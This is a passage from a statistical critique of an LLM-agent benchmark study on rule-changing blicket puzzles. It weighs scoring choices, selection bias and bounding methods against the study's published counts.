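| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 0.038 | 1.00 | 0.013 |

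CG+DB beats Base at the usual 0.05 level on every measure. The graph (CG) makes a significant difference only on reasoning-eligible accuracy, which is also the only measure on which the monitors don't. The conclusion that the complete system did better in this run therefore doesn't depend on the choice of measure, but the division of credit between the graph and the monitors does.

The results also need some caution because they come from twelve tests on one set of episodes. A strict correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and only two results would pass, both comparing Base with CG+DB. That correction is probably too severe because the four measures overlap so much, but *p*-values of 0.038 and 0.044 are weak evidence across twelve tests.

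The shares also depend on the order in which the designers added the components. No agent had monitors without a context graph, so the graph's share is the gain from adding it first, and the monitors' share is the further gain from adding them to the graph. Monitors that could run without a graph might have gained much less, or they might have gained nearly as much, leaving little for the graph to add.

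The runs with the easy new rule show how unusual the reasoning-eligible ranking is. Across Runs 03, 04 and 06, again by calculation from the published counts, CG comes last on three of the four measures:

| Runs 03, 04 and 06 | Base | CG | CG+DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 96/110 (87.3%) | 85/110 (77.3%) | 98/110 (89.1%) |
| Post-switch accuracy | 79/93 (84.9%) | 74/99 (74.7%) | 94/106 (88.7%) |
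| New-rule rate | 79/110 (71.8%) | 74/110 (67.3%) | 94/110 (85.5%) |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 79/81 (97.5%) | 74/75 (98.7%) | 94/96 (97.9%) |

CG leads only in the last row, by less than a point. Its new-rule rate is 4.5 points below Base's here but 18 points above it in Run 08. This fits the idea that the graph's advice on testing combinations helps only when the new rule is hard to find.

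### Counting unreached episodes as failures

An advantage of the new-rule rate over reasoning-eligible accuracy is that an agent can't change which episodes count by stopping early, because the denominator is always 50.

Medical statisticians use the same device. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug trials, covers events after treatment starts that complicate the result, such as a patient stopping the drug because of side effects. One option is a *composite* outcome, which counts stopping the drug as "another mode of failure" and so keeps everyone who started the trial in the analysis. According to the guideline, this matters most when the event is death. If a drug saves lives, doctors may want to know how well the survivors function, but reporting only the survivors' average would be inappropriate.

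An agent that answers before the rule changes likewise has no result on the new rule to average. Under the new-rule rate, it correctly counts as not having found the new rule.

A composite outcome has to mean the same thing in every group. *When do composite estimands answer non-causal questions?* (Kahan, Pham and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated trial comparing six and twelve months of tuberculosis treatment, in which stopping early counted as failure. The two treatments worked equally well, and patients dropped out at the same rate in the first six months. But only the twelve-month patients could drop out in months seven to twelve, so more of them were counted as failures. The shorter treatment looked 10 points better on average, and the difference was significant in 89% of the simulated trials.

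The new-rule rate passes this check if all three agents in Run 08 faced the same switch point, as the design implies. It would fail if one agent had a switch point of 3 and another had 5, because four activations would take the first agent past the switch but not the second.

The more serious objection is that the agent's answers in the pre-switch episodes were correct when it gave them. Counting them as failures makes little sense unless the aim is to measure whether agents discover rule changes rather than whether they answer correctly.

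If a pre-switch answer gets partial credit *w*, between 0 and 1, Base scores 22 + 13*w* points out of 50, CG scores 31 + 3*w* and CG+DB scores 41 + 4*w*. Setting *w* to 0 gives the new-rule rate, and setting it to 1 gives raw accuracy. Base and CG tie at *w* = 0.9, so Base ranks ahead of CG only if a pre-switch answer deserves more than 90% of the credit for finding the new rule. CG+DB ranks first for every value of *w*.

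### How a mostly accurate mark can reverse a comparison

Raw accuracy and the new-rule rate differ only on the 20 pre-switch episodes (13 + 3 + 4), so 130 of the 150 episodes (87%) get the same mark under both. The 20 episodes are still enough to turn CG's 18-point lead on the new-rule rate into a 2-point deficit on raw accuracy.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) explains that the error in a measured difference between two groups equals the difference between the groups' scoring errors, so equal errors cancel, however large they are. The paper studied an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in chatbot answers. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 266 of 288 responses (92%). But on matched questions it showed a 9.3-point difference between two prompts where the reference rater found 2.3 points, because it produced more false positives under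 one prompt than under the other.

If the score is meant to measure whether an agent finds the new rule, raw accuracy overstates Base by 26 points, CG by 6 and CG+DB by 8. The comparison of Base with CG is therefore off by 26 − 6 = 20 points, the difference between +18 and −2. The comparison of CG with CG+DB is off by only 2 points, so the gap is similar on both measures (22 and 20).

### Splitting up the changes in raw accuracy

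The same counts show where each change in raw accuracy came from. Write *c* for the share of pre-switch episodes, *e* for the eligibility rate and *q* for reasoning-eligible accuracy, so that raw accuracy is *c* + *e* × *q*. The change from one agent to the next is then:

change in *c* + (change in *e* × average *q*) + (change in *q* × average *e*)

The averages are taken over the two agents, and the three parts always add up to the whole change. From Base to CG they are:

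- (3 − 13)/50 = −20.0 points from fewer pre-switch successes
- (0.66 − 0.60) × 83.6 = +5.0 points from more eligible episodes
- (93.9 − 73.3) × 0.63 = +13.0 points from better accuracy in eligible episodes

From CG to CG+DB the corresponding parts are +2.0, +18.9 and +1.1.

| Change in raw accuracy | Pre-switch successes | More eligible episodes | Better accuracy in them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
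| Base to CG | −20.0 | +5.0 | +13.0 | −2.0 |
| CG to CG+DB | +2.0 | +18.9 | +1.1 | +22.0 |

This gives a fairer picture of the context graph than either headline score. CG had ten fewer pre-switch episodes than Base, but only three more eligible episodes, because it also had seven more exactly-N episodes, which score zero. If all ten had been eligible and CG had kept the same accuracy on eligible episodes, its raw score would have been 3/50 + (40/50 × 31/33), or 81%.

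The monitors' gain, by contrast, came almost entirely from making more episodes eligible, which supports the study's account of what they do. Reasoning-eligible accuracy barely reflects the monitors because it divides by the number of eligible episodes, so an agent doesn't score higher just for having more of them.

Economists and demographers have long used this kind of split. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), for example, uses a version named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa to separate changes in the mix of jobs from changes within jobs. A known weakness of the method is that when the eligibility rate and accuracy both change, part of the gain comes from their interaction, and the analyst has to decide where to assign it. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) treats the weights as adjustable, and *Do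 covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion.

In Run 08, the choice of weighting matters little for neighboring agents. From Base to CG, the joint part is 0.06 × 20.6, or 1.2 points, so the gain from accuracy is between 12.4 and 13.6 points under any weighting. The choice matters more between Base and CG+DB. Comparing them directly gives 21.9 points for eligibility and 16.1 for accuracy, while adding up the two smaller steps gives 23.9 and 14.1, but no weighting changes the sign of either contribution.

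### Reporting the counts instead of choosing one score

Evaluators can calculate all of these measures from four counts per agent, so they don't have to pick one. The counts are pre-switch episodes (13 for Base), exactly-N episodes (7), eligible episodes (30) and correct eligible episodes (22). For Base, raw accuracy is (13 + 22)/50, post-switch accuracy is 22/(7 + 30), the new-rule rate is 22/50 and reasoning-eligible accuracy is 22/30.

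The counts can't be recovered from a percentage score, since 73.3% could be 22 of 30 episodes, 11 of 15 or 33 of 45. Printing the four counts adds one line to a table and lets readers choose a different denominator. Readers need a record of each agent's outcome on each task only if they want to compare agents task by task.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) splits an agent's overall success rate into *coverage*, the probability that a correct solution appears somewhere in the run, and *selection*, the probability that the agent submits a correct solution given that it found one. The overall rate is the product of the two. In the same way, the new-rule rate is the eligibility rate times reasoning-eligible accuracy, which gives 0.60 × 73.3%, or 44%, for Base and 0.66 × 93.9%, or 62%, for CG.

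Guidance for clinical trials is similar. ICH suggests that results for a subgroup defined by later events include the proportion of patients in it, and Kahan and colleagues recommend reporting each component of a composite outcome separately. Alderete and colleagues largely do this. Their chart of Run 08 divides each agent's 50 episodes into pre-switch successes, exactly-N failures, and right and wrong eligible answers, but the abstract gives only the 94%.

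## Were the excluded episodes really beyond the agent's control?

The excluded episodes were only partly beyond the agent's control. An agent can't know which activation will change the rule, so a single exactly-N failure can be bad luck. But the agent decides when to answer and what to test last, which affects how often it fails this way. The study also defines the exactly-N group by the number of activations, not by what the agent observed, so the group can include agents that had already seen the old rule fail.

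### The case for bad luck

Alderete and colleagues write that an exactly-N episode is "not a failure of reasoning", because the agent has seen no sign of the new rule when it answers. The wrong answers fit this account. The agents gave the old answer, A and B, in all 24 exactly-N episodes of Run 08's main comparison, and in all 9 that occurred among 50 extra episodes with a shorter step budget. If they had seen A and B stop working, they would probably have given a different answer at least some of the time.

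A comparison with pre-switch episodes also supports the exclusion. With a switch point of 3, an agent that answers after two activations is right, while one that first confirms the same answer with a third activation is wrong. If stopping early is a fault, the agent that stopped after two activations made the bigger mistake, yet it gets the credit.

An agent also can't protect itself by repeating the test that works. Trying A and B again will reveal the change if the rule has already changed, but if it hasn't, the extra try may be the one that changes it, leaving the agent no better off. An agent that always stops after *k* successes falls into the trap whenever *N* equals *k*.

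### The agent still chose when to stop

The agents' design evidently affected how often they stopped at the wrong moment. In Run 08, the rate of exactly-N failures was 6% for CG+DB, 14% for Base and 28% for CG. These agents were built on the same model, so their rates should have been similar if the failures were pure luck, but the difference between CG and CG+DB is too large to be chance.

A low exactly-N rate isn't always a sign of skill, though. Run 06 included 50 episodes per agent with a switch point of 5 and the easy new rule. Base never fell into the trap, while CG did so 5 times and CG+DB 8 times. The difference between 0 and 8 is unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided Fisher *p* = 0.006, calculated from the published counts). Base avoided the trap mostly by answering before the fifth activation, which it did in 47 of its 50 episodes. The rate therefore depends on how an agent's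 usual number of activations compares with the switch point, which the benchmark's designers chose.

As a precaution, a careful agent could follow its last success with A and B by trying something that shouldn't work if its theory is right. In the easy version, C alone would do. Under the old rule, the machine stays off, so the test doesn't add to the activation count and can't trigger the change. Under the new rule, the machine comes on, and the agent learns that its theory is wrong. Alderete and colleagues write that agents have to test C, D and E anyway, so an agent that left those tests until last would have discovered the change. In the harder version, it would have to try C, D and E together without both A and B, which is much less obvious.

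The agents had little reason to take this precaution. Their instructions describe a machine that "follows a hidden rule", and if the rule never changes, the order of the tests doesn't matter. Given those instructions, an agent that confirms A and B and then answers has reasoned well. But it has fallen short by the standard of the study, which tests whether agents question the assumption of a single fixed rule.

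Alderete and colleagues can reply that they don't hide these failures, since they report the exactly-N rate as part of a separate ability, reasoning eligibility, and credit the monitors with improving it. That is a good answer to the complaint that the main measure leaves something out, at least for readers who look at both numbers, but it doesn't justify the label "structural luck". They apply that label to exactly-N episodes when they score reasoning, but treat the same episodes as evidence of a capability when they assess the monitors. Their abstract even credits the monitors with "preventing premature commitment to outdated hypotheses", which sounds like preventing a reasoning failure. It would be more consistent to say that the study measures two skills, knowing when to stop and working out the new rule, and that its main score covers only the second.

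### Do language-model agents stop too early?

Other researchers treat the decision to stop as part of an agent's job. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) borrow the term *epistemic action* from cognitive science for an action that improves the evidence for a later choice, such as turning an object over to see its other side. They argue that designers have paid too little attention to whether an agent's evidence is ready for the decision at hand. Samiei and colleagues also let people and models decide when to stop testing their machine, and didn't exclude anyone for stopping too soon.

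There is a good deal of evidence that language models explore too little. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a puzzle. In one puzzle, the model explores a tree of hidden rewards in which some branches start well and then stall, while others start badly but lead to the highest rewards. Models often committed early to a poor option. Across three puzzles, GPT-5 earned 62% to 93% as much as search programs a few lines long. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results, although the researchers proved that splitting them can't help an ideal searcher.

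*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports similar behavior in a task where an agent repeatedly chooses which of two other agents to give work to. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds each, agents usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and kept it, though it was often the worse of the two.

In both of these studies the number of turns was fixed, so the agents' mistake was to stop exploring, not to end the episode. The same is true of *Failing to Falsify*, which has the most relevant design because it includes a blicket task. Its main experiment adapts a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. The rule was that the numbers increase. Of the 29 people, 6 were correct the first time they announced a rule. They had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted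 their current guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Testing mainly cases that fit one's own guess is a form of *confirmation bias*.

The researchers had language models play a similar game for 45 rounds, stating a guess and then proposing a test in each. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B had a ratio of only 0.14 and found the rule in 41% of 80 games. Prompting it to propose a triple opposite in some respect to the previous one raised the ratio to 0.54 and the success rate to 61%. On average, this prompt and another based on research with people raised success from 42% to 56%, which matches the results with thinking mode on. With thinking mode off, the published success rates average 19% without either prompt, 25% with the "opposites" prompt and 13% with the other, so the prompts didn't reliably help weaker reasoners.

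The blicket version had 192 games with four or eight objects. The "opposites" prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success rate, again in thinking mode, from 57% to 86%. A model succeeded if any of its 45 guesses was right, so these results show that models choose poor tests, not that they answer too soon. They are still relevant to the trap because the models neglected tests like trying C alone after confirming A and B. Confirming tests are useful too, since trying A and B again is the quickest way to find out that the rule has changed.

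An agent's stated plans do not reliably show whether it has explored enough. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares the intention to explore in a model's written reasoning with the experiments it then proposed. The two had no detectable correlation on two of three measures of actual exploration. Giving the model a tool that estimated uncertainty made all three correlations positive, which is further evidence that an agent's design affects how it explores.

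Settling early isn't always a mistake. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use the term *premature commitment* only for cases in which settling early prevents a useful revision. They ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar the model's internal states were partway through. The similarity was about as high on questions the agent kept getting wrong in the same way (0.93) as on those it usually got right (0.90), so it couldn't show whether the agent had settled too soon. By their definition, an exactly-N answer looks premature because another test could have led the agent to revise it, but that doesn't make the answer unreasonable given the evidence the agent had.

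None of this research tested Sonnet 4.5 on a machine whose rule changes, so it can't show why the agents in Run 08 stopped when they did. It does show that language models commonly stop searching too early, and that better prompts and tools can reduce this problem. An evaluator who wants to know how well agents reason has good cause to measure early stopping.

### What the activation count misses

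Agents can also see important evidence and ignore it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments where complete solutions had been left for them to find. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents in over 90% of runs read about a command that returns the solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. The paper attributes this to a lack of curiosity, although some agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. Either way, an agent could plausibly watch A and B fail and still answer "A and B".

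The reasoning-eligible measure would misclassify that agent because a failed test of A and B doesn't increase the activation count. It would also misclassify an agent that noticed the failure and then spent its remaining steps searching unsuccessfully for the new rule.

The published counts imply that in at least two exactly-N episodes, the agent had seen evidence of the rule change and had even been notified of it, unless the paper's explanation of these failures is wrong. In the episodes with a switch point of 5, the rule-change monitor fired in 21 of CG+DB's episodes, and the agent failed in 2 of those. According to the paper, the monitor correctly detected the change in such cases, but the agent then failed to find the new rule or ran out of steps. Those 2 must be exactly-N episodes, because CG+DB failed only in its 8 exactly-N episodes and got all 19 eligible episodes and all 23 pre-switch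 episodes right.

The same comparison shows no such cases among CG+DB's 6 exactly-N episodes in Runs 03 and 04, and at most one among its 4 episodes in Run 06 with a switch point of 3. That brings the total to two or three out of 18. The true number could be higher, because the monitor doesn't check before the tenth step and may miss evidence after that.

The problem could be more widespread in Run 08. If the rule-change monitor rescues agents that have already seen the old rule fail, some of CG's 14 exactly-N episodes probably also contain evidence of that failure, with no monitor to flag it.

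This is only an inference, and the episodes with a switch point of 5 suggest another explanation. CG+DB reached the fifth activation in 27 of 50 episodes and CG in only 9 (*p* < 0.001, calculated from the published counts). The rule hadn't changed before then, so the monitor had no real change to detect, but CG+DB was already exploring for longer. One possible cause is the monitor for lack of progress, which can fire after six steps if the machine has never come on and prompts the agent to consider other possibilities, including rule changes. An agent that starts by testing five objects one at a time could easily set it off. If the monitors simply make agents explore for longer, CG+DB would pass a switch point of 3 more often without needing a rescue.

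The study's traces would show whether the excluded episodes were beyond the agent's control, because they record every action, the machine's response and each monitor's score. Neither the traces nor the code appears to be public, although one passage in the paper describes the code as fully released.

The activation count causes another problem. An agent becomes eligible only after it has turned the machine on under the new rule, and turning it on is part of the task. Five objects allow 32 combinations, including the empty machine. Under the easy new rule, the 16 combinations that include C turn the machine on. Under the harder rule, only the 4 that include C, D and E together do. An agent that notices the change but never finds one of those 4 has failed at the search, yet the measure treats it as caught in the trap and excludes it. This probably didn't happen much in Run 08, since every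 exactly-N agent answered "A and B". With more objects or a weaker model, the exclusion could remove some of the worst failures from the score.

In Run 08, CG's lead over Base is fairly robust to misclassification, but even one misclassified episode could make that lead statistically insignificant. If one of CG's 14 exactly-N episodes belonged among its eligible failures, its accuracy would fall from 31/33 (93.9%) to 31/34 (91.2%), and the two-sided *p*-value for its difference from Base would rise from 0.038 to 0.096. CG would lose its lead only if at least 10 of the 14 belonged there (with 10, its accuracy would be 31/43, or 72.1%, against Base's 73.3%). These calculations assume that all 7 of Base's exactly-N episodes remain excluded.

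### Were pre-switch answers always correct?

An agent that answers before the switch still has to find the original two-blicket rule, so the task doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The agents' perfect scores with a fixed rule show that all three could find it reliably. When Alderete and colleagues call pre-switch answers "trivially correct", they are therefore describing how easy the puzzle was for Sonnet 4.5.

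The study's own results also seem to contain an exception. With a budget of 50 steps, CG+DB ran 25 episodes, of which 20 were eligible and 4 were exactly-N, leaving one pre-switch episode. The agent got 18 episodes right, all of them eligible, so it must have got the pre-switch episode wrong. The study doesn't discuss this episode, but the agent may have run out of steps before it could answer.

The published counts for Runs 03, 04, 06 and 08 are an exception, though one that hardly affects the results. They include 169 pre-switch episodes: 32 in the pooled runs with a switch point of 3, 111 in those with a switch point of 5, and 26 in Run 08. Agents got 168 of them right.

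Other models would probably do worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 10 of 24 conjunctive puzzles on Samiei and colleagues' four-object machine, and o4-mini solved 6. If models like these answered before the rule changed, many of their answers would be wrong because they hadn't solved the original puzzle. The reasoning-eligible measure would exclude those failures too, even though they are failures of reasoning.

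## Why can equally good reasoners get different conditional scores?

Two agents that reason equally well can get different conditional scores because the measure scores them on different episodes. The agent whose eligible episodes are easier scores higher. This can happen even when their eligibility rates are equal, because the eligible episodes can differ.

### Three agents with the same ability

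Suppose a benchmark has 100 episodes, half easy and half hard. Once an episode is eligible, every agent has a 90% chance of solving it if it is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. The agents differ only in when they stop exploring:

- Agent A gives up early when the evidence is confusing. It is eligible in 80% of easy episodes and 20% of hard ones.
- Agent B is eligible in 80% of both.
- Agent C answers quickly when a puzzle looks simple and keeps going when it doesn't. It is eligible in 20% of easy episodes and 80% of hard ones.

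| Agent | Eligible easy episodes | Eligible hard episodes | Expected correct answers | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 36 + 5 = 41 | 41/50 (82%) |
| B | 40 | 40 | 36 + 20 = 56 | 56/80 (70%) |
| C | 10 | 40 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 29/50 (58%) |

A leads C by 24 points, although the two reason equally well, because 40 of A's 50 eligible episodes are easy and 40 of C's 50 are hard. Comparing their eligibility rates would not reveal this difference, since both are eligible in 50 of the 100 episodes.

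A better reasoner can even get a lower conditional score. Suppose C improves until it solves 95% of easy episodes and 60% of hard ones, which beats A on both. Its conditional accuracy is then 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, still 15 points below A's.

Equally good reasoners can get different conditional scores only if something affects both whether an episode becomes eligible and whether the agent solves it. In the example, that is the difficulty of the task. In the blicket puzzles of Alderete and colleagues, it is more likely the way the agent explores, because the puzzles are much alike. For example, an agent that piles all five objects onto the machine in Run 08 can become eligible without working out which ones matter. That may have happened in some of Base's 8 eligible failures, in which it named all five objects.

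### Selecting on something the treatment affects

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups are alike on average. The comparison stays fair if the analyst keeps everyone, or a subgroup defined by something fixed beforehand, such as age, but it can become unfair if the analyst keeps only people who later reached a state the treatment influenced. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, writes that this "de-randomizes" the experiment, because the remaining groups are no longer comparable. In a test of agents, the choice of agent is the treatment, and whether an episode is eligible for scoring is the later state.

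Medical statisticians usually use survival to explain the problem. Suppose a trial measures quality of life after a year, which is possible only for patients who are still alive. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* uses age as an example of a factor that affects both survival and quality of life. If a new drug keeps more elderly patients alive, average quality of life among survivors can fall even though the drug has made nobody's life worse. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, point out that comparing survivors who took the drug with survivors who didn't means comparing two different populations. The difference between them need not be the drug's effect on either population.

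In Run 08, CG was 20.6 points more accurate than Base on eligible episodes. That figure compares CG's accuracy on its 33 eligible episodes with Base's accuracy on its 30, so it doesn't establish how much the context graph would improve accuracy on any single set of episodes.

### Which episodes would be eligible under either agent?

In 2002 the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed sorting the people in a trial by what would happen to them under each treatment, whichever one they actually received. They called the resulting groups *principal strata*. With two agents, there are four:

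| | Eligible if CG runs it | Not eligible if CG runs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Eligible if Base runs it** | Always-eligible | Eligible only with Base |
| **Not eligible if Base runs it** | Eligible only with CG | Never eligible |

An episode's group doesn't depend on which agent runs it, so selecting by group is as harmless as selecting by age. But only the always-eligible group allows a like-for-like comparison of reasoning-eligible accuracy, because only one agent has an eligible result in the two mixed groups, and neither does in the last group.

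Base's 30 eligible episodes and CG's 33 each include some that are eligible with both Base and CG and some that are eligible with only one of them. The published gap therefore combines the graph's effect on the shared episodes with any differences between the episodes that are not shared.

Comparing A and C only on always-eligible episodes removes the false gap between them. Suppose that A's eligibility is independent of C's at each level of difficulty. Both would then be eligible in 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8 easy episodes and 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 hard ones. On average, each agent would solve 7.2 of the easy episodes and 4 of the hard ones, for a total of 11.2 out of 16, or 70%.

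Nobody can observe the groups directly. When Base runs an episode, the record shows whether it became eligible with Base, but not whether it would have with CG. Evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they can give the same task to both agents. This would reveal the groups if an agent behaved identically every time it attempted a task, but language-model agents generally don't.

### What happened when researchers dropped participants

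Social scientists have the same problem with *manipulation checks*, questions that test whether participants took in the material an experiment gave them. Researchers often drop participants who fail. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that did this, and showed that dropping participants can bias the result by an unknown amount in an unknown direction.

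They also proved that equal failure rates don't make it safe to drop people who fail the check, because different kinds of people may fail under each treatment, as happens with agents A and C. A researcher can look for this problem by comparing the background characteristics of the people who remain in each group. A real imbalance shows that the treatment affected who passed, but balance doesn't rule this out, since the groups may differ in ways nobody measured. Dropping people is harmless if they take the check before the treatment.

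Aronow and colleagues tested the consequences by repeating a 2013 survey about a hypothetical American strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear weapons lab. Each participant read that a nuclear strike would be 90% effective and that a conventional strike would be 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on the version. The original researchers dropped everyone who misjudged the size of this difference, and found that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike became less effective.

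The repeat survey kept the answers of all 2,733 participants, and support was nearly the same in the 70% and 45% versions. Some people had mistaken a moderate disadvantage for a large one, and dropping them had hidden how strongly the 70% version moved opinion. The original finding became stronger with everyone included, so the exclusions had understated it, but the researchers couldn't have known that without the missing answers. Failure rates were nearly equal in the 90% and 45% versions (6.4% and 7.5%), although different kinds of people failed.

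Coppock reanalyzed an experiment in which local election officials received emails asking what a person needs to do to vote. Some emails came from Latino names and others from non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the first group and 70.5% of the second. The original researchers had also compared how friendly the answers were, which is possible only when there is an answer. Coppock estimated the effect of a Latino name on friendliness in four ways:

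| Method | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only the emails that got an answer | −3.5 | −7.5 to 0.5 |
| Count no answer as "not friendly" | −6.1 | −9.5 to −2.7 |
| Compare matched pairs of officials who both answered | −5.6 | −10.4 to −0.7 |
| Find the possible range for officials who would answer either name | −65.8 to 64.5 | −73.0 to 72.6 |

The first estimate corresponds to reasoning-eligible accuracy, and it is the only one of the first three that isn't statistically significant. The second keeps every email by changing the outcome, as the new-rule rate does for agents. The third depends on the untestable assumption that both officials in a pair would still have answered if the names had been swapped.

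The last row covers the always-responders, the counterpart of always-eligible episodes, with almost no assumptions about who they are. The range is so wide because the published response rates imply only that at least 64.8 + 70.5 − 100 = 35.3% of officials are in this group, and almost any result is possible for a group that small when its members are unknown.

### Bounds for Run 08 if the graph never costs an episode its eligibility

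An extra assumption can greatly narrow the range. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) studied the Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. A randomized study had compared applicants who could enroll with applicants who couldn't. But only people with jobs have wages, and the program affected who had a job.

Lee assumed that the program could affect employment in only one direction, an assumption called *monotonicity*. If the program never keeps anyone from working, everyone who works without it would also work with it. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the same inference about a trial of remote care for patients at home. If the care never shortens a life, patients who survive without it would also survive with it.

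The workers in the training group then consist of people who would have had jobs anyway and extra people whom the program brought into work. The employment rates show how many extra workers there are, though not who they are. Their share of the workers in the training group is:

(higher employment rate − lower employment rate) / higher employment rate

Removing that share of the highest earners gives the lowest possible average wage for the others, and removing the same share of the lowest earners gives the highest. For week 90 of the study, Lee estimated that the program raised wages by 4.2% to 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. The range was narrow because there were very few extra workers to remove. After four years, filling in the missing wages with extreme values gave a range from about −75% to +80%, while Lee's method ruled out effects below −3.7% and above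 11.2% after allowing for sampling error.

The method also works for right and wrong answers. The following bounds for Run 08 are calculations from the published counts, on the assumption that CG never makes an episode ineligible that would have been eligible with Base:

1. Base was eligible in 30 of 50 episodes and CG in 33 of 50. The extra share is (0.66 − 0.60)/0.66 = 9.1%, or 3 of CG's 33 eligible episodes.
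2. CG got 31 of the 33 right. If it got all 3 extra episodes right, it got 28 of the other 30 right (93.3%).
3. If the 3 extra episodes include both of CG's wrong answers, it got all of the other 30 right (100%).
4. Base got 22 of 30 right (73.3%). The graph's gain on always-eligible episodes is therefore between 93.3 − 73.3 = 20.0 points and 100 − 73.3 = 26.7 points.

The published gain of 20.6 points is close to the bottom of that range. If the assumption holds, selection could have overstated the gain by less than one point at most, but could have understated it by up to six points.

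The same steps apply to the monitors. CG+DB was eligible in 43 episodes, 10 more than CG, and got 41 right. If it got all 10 extra episodes right, it scored 31/33 (93.9%) on the rest. If the 10 included both of its wrong answers, it scored 33/33 (100%) on the rest. CG also scored 31/33, so the monitors' gain on episodes eligible with both agents is between 0 and 6.1 points.

These ranges add to the uncertainty about the graph's 94% share of the gain. If adding a component never makes an episode ineligible, Base's 30 eligible episodes would be eligible for all three agents. On those 30, CG and CG+DB would each get between 28 and 30 right, which is 6 to 8 more than Base, so the graph's share of the total gain could be anywhere from 75% (6/8) to 133% (8/6).

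### Bounds without that assumption

A method that the statisticians Zhang and Rubin published in 2003 does without monotonicity. It starts from the smallest possible overlap between the two sets of eligible episodes:

1. Base was not eligible in 20 episodes and CG was not eligible in 17. Even if these were all different episodes, at least 50 − 20 − 17 = 13 would be eligible with both.
2. Base got 22 eligible episodes right and 8 wrong. On a shared 13, its score could be as high as 13/13 (100%) or as low as 5/13 (38.5%).
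3. CG got 31 right and 2 wrong. On a shared 13, its score could be as high as 13/13 (100%) or as low as 11/13 (84.6%).
4. The graph's gain is therefore between 84.6 − 100 = −15.4 points and 100 − 38.5 = +61.5 points.

The next table gives the corresponding ranges for each pair of agents, in percentage points. CG and CG+DB overlap on at least 26 episodes, and Base and CG+DB overlap on at least 23.

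| Gain in accuracy | Published | With monotonicity | Without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG over Base | 20.6 | 20.0 to 26.7 | −15.4 to +61.5 |
| CG+DB over CG | 1.4 | 0 to 6.1 | −7.7 to +7.7 |
| CG+DB over Base | 22.0 | 20.0 to 26.7 | −4.3 to +34.8 |

Without monotonicity, the counts alone can't show that either component improves reasoning on the episodes eligible for both agents. The complete system comes closest to showing an improvement, because its high eligibility rate guarantees more overlap with Base. Lee notes that this method gives no useful limits unless the two eligibility rates add up to more than 100%, since otherwise the agents might share no eligible episodes.

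All these ranges treat the 50 observed episodes per agent as if they gave the exact rates, so sampling error adds further uncertainty. The difference in eligibility between Base and CG is 6 points, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −13 to +25, so even the number of episodes to remove is uncertain. As a rough check, a two-sided Fisher test gives *p* = 0.08 at the low end of the monotonicity range (28/30 against 22/30) and *p* = 0.005 at the high end (30/30 against 22/30). Even with monotonicity, the evidence for the graph's gain therefore ranges from suggestive to fairly strong, depending on which 3 episodes were the extra ones.

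### Is monotonicity plausible here?

The counts in Run 08 are compatible with monotonicity. The graph may have made the agent explore for longer, so that 10 episodes reached the switch instead of ending before it, and 7 of those got no further. If so, the exactly-N rate could be higher without the graph having made any eligible episode ineligible.

The earlier runs with the easy new rule are harder to explain this way. CG was eligible less often than Base in Run 04 (20 episodes against 24, out of 30) and in Run 06 with a switch point of 3 (34 against 38, out of 50). Across the pooled runs, CG had 12 more exactly-N episodes than Base but only 6 fewer pre-switch episodes, which left it with 6 fewer eligible episodes (75 against 81, out of 110). That difference could easily be due to chance. If it isn't, the other 6 exactly-N episodes must correspond to episodes in which Base would have become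 eligible.

An evaluator using Lee's method on those runs would have to assume the opposite, that adding the graph never makes an episode eligible. There is no obvious reason for the direction to change, since the puzzle works the same way until the rule switches. The graph's advice on testing combinations might help an agent turn the machine on under the harder new rule. But the agents that fell into the trap all answered "A and B", which doesn't suggest they were searching for a new rule.

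Monotonicity is more plausible for the monitors. CG+DB was eligible more often than CG in every batch, and the monitors mostly give the agent reasons to keep investigating. But a counterexample comes from a different condition, in which the order of placement mattered and agents had 125 steps. Alderete and colleagues report that the monitors then led to "premature convergence" and that CG+DB lost its advantage, so a notification can evidently make an agent settle on an answer too soon.

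None of this tests monotonicity, which Lee calls "fundamentally untestable" because a component that makes more episodes eligible overall could still make some ineligible.

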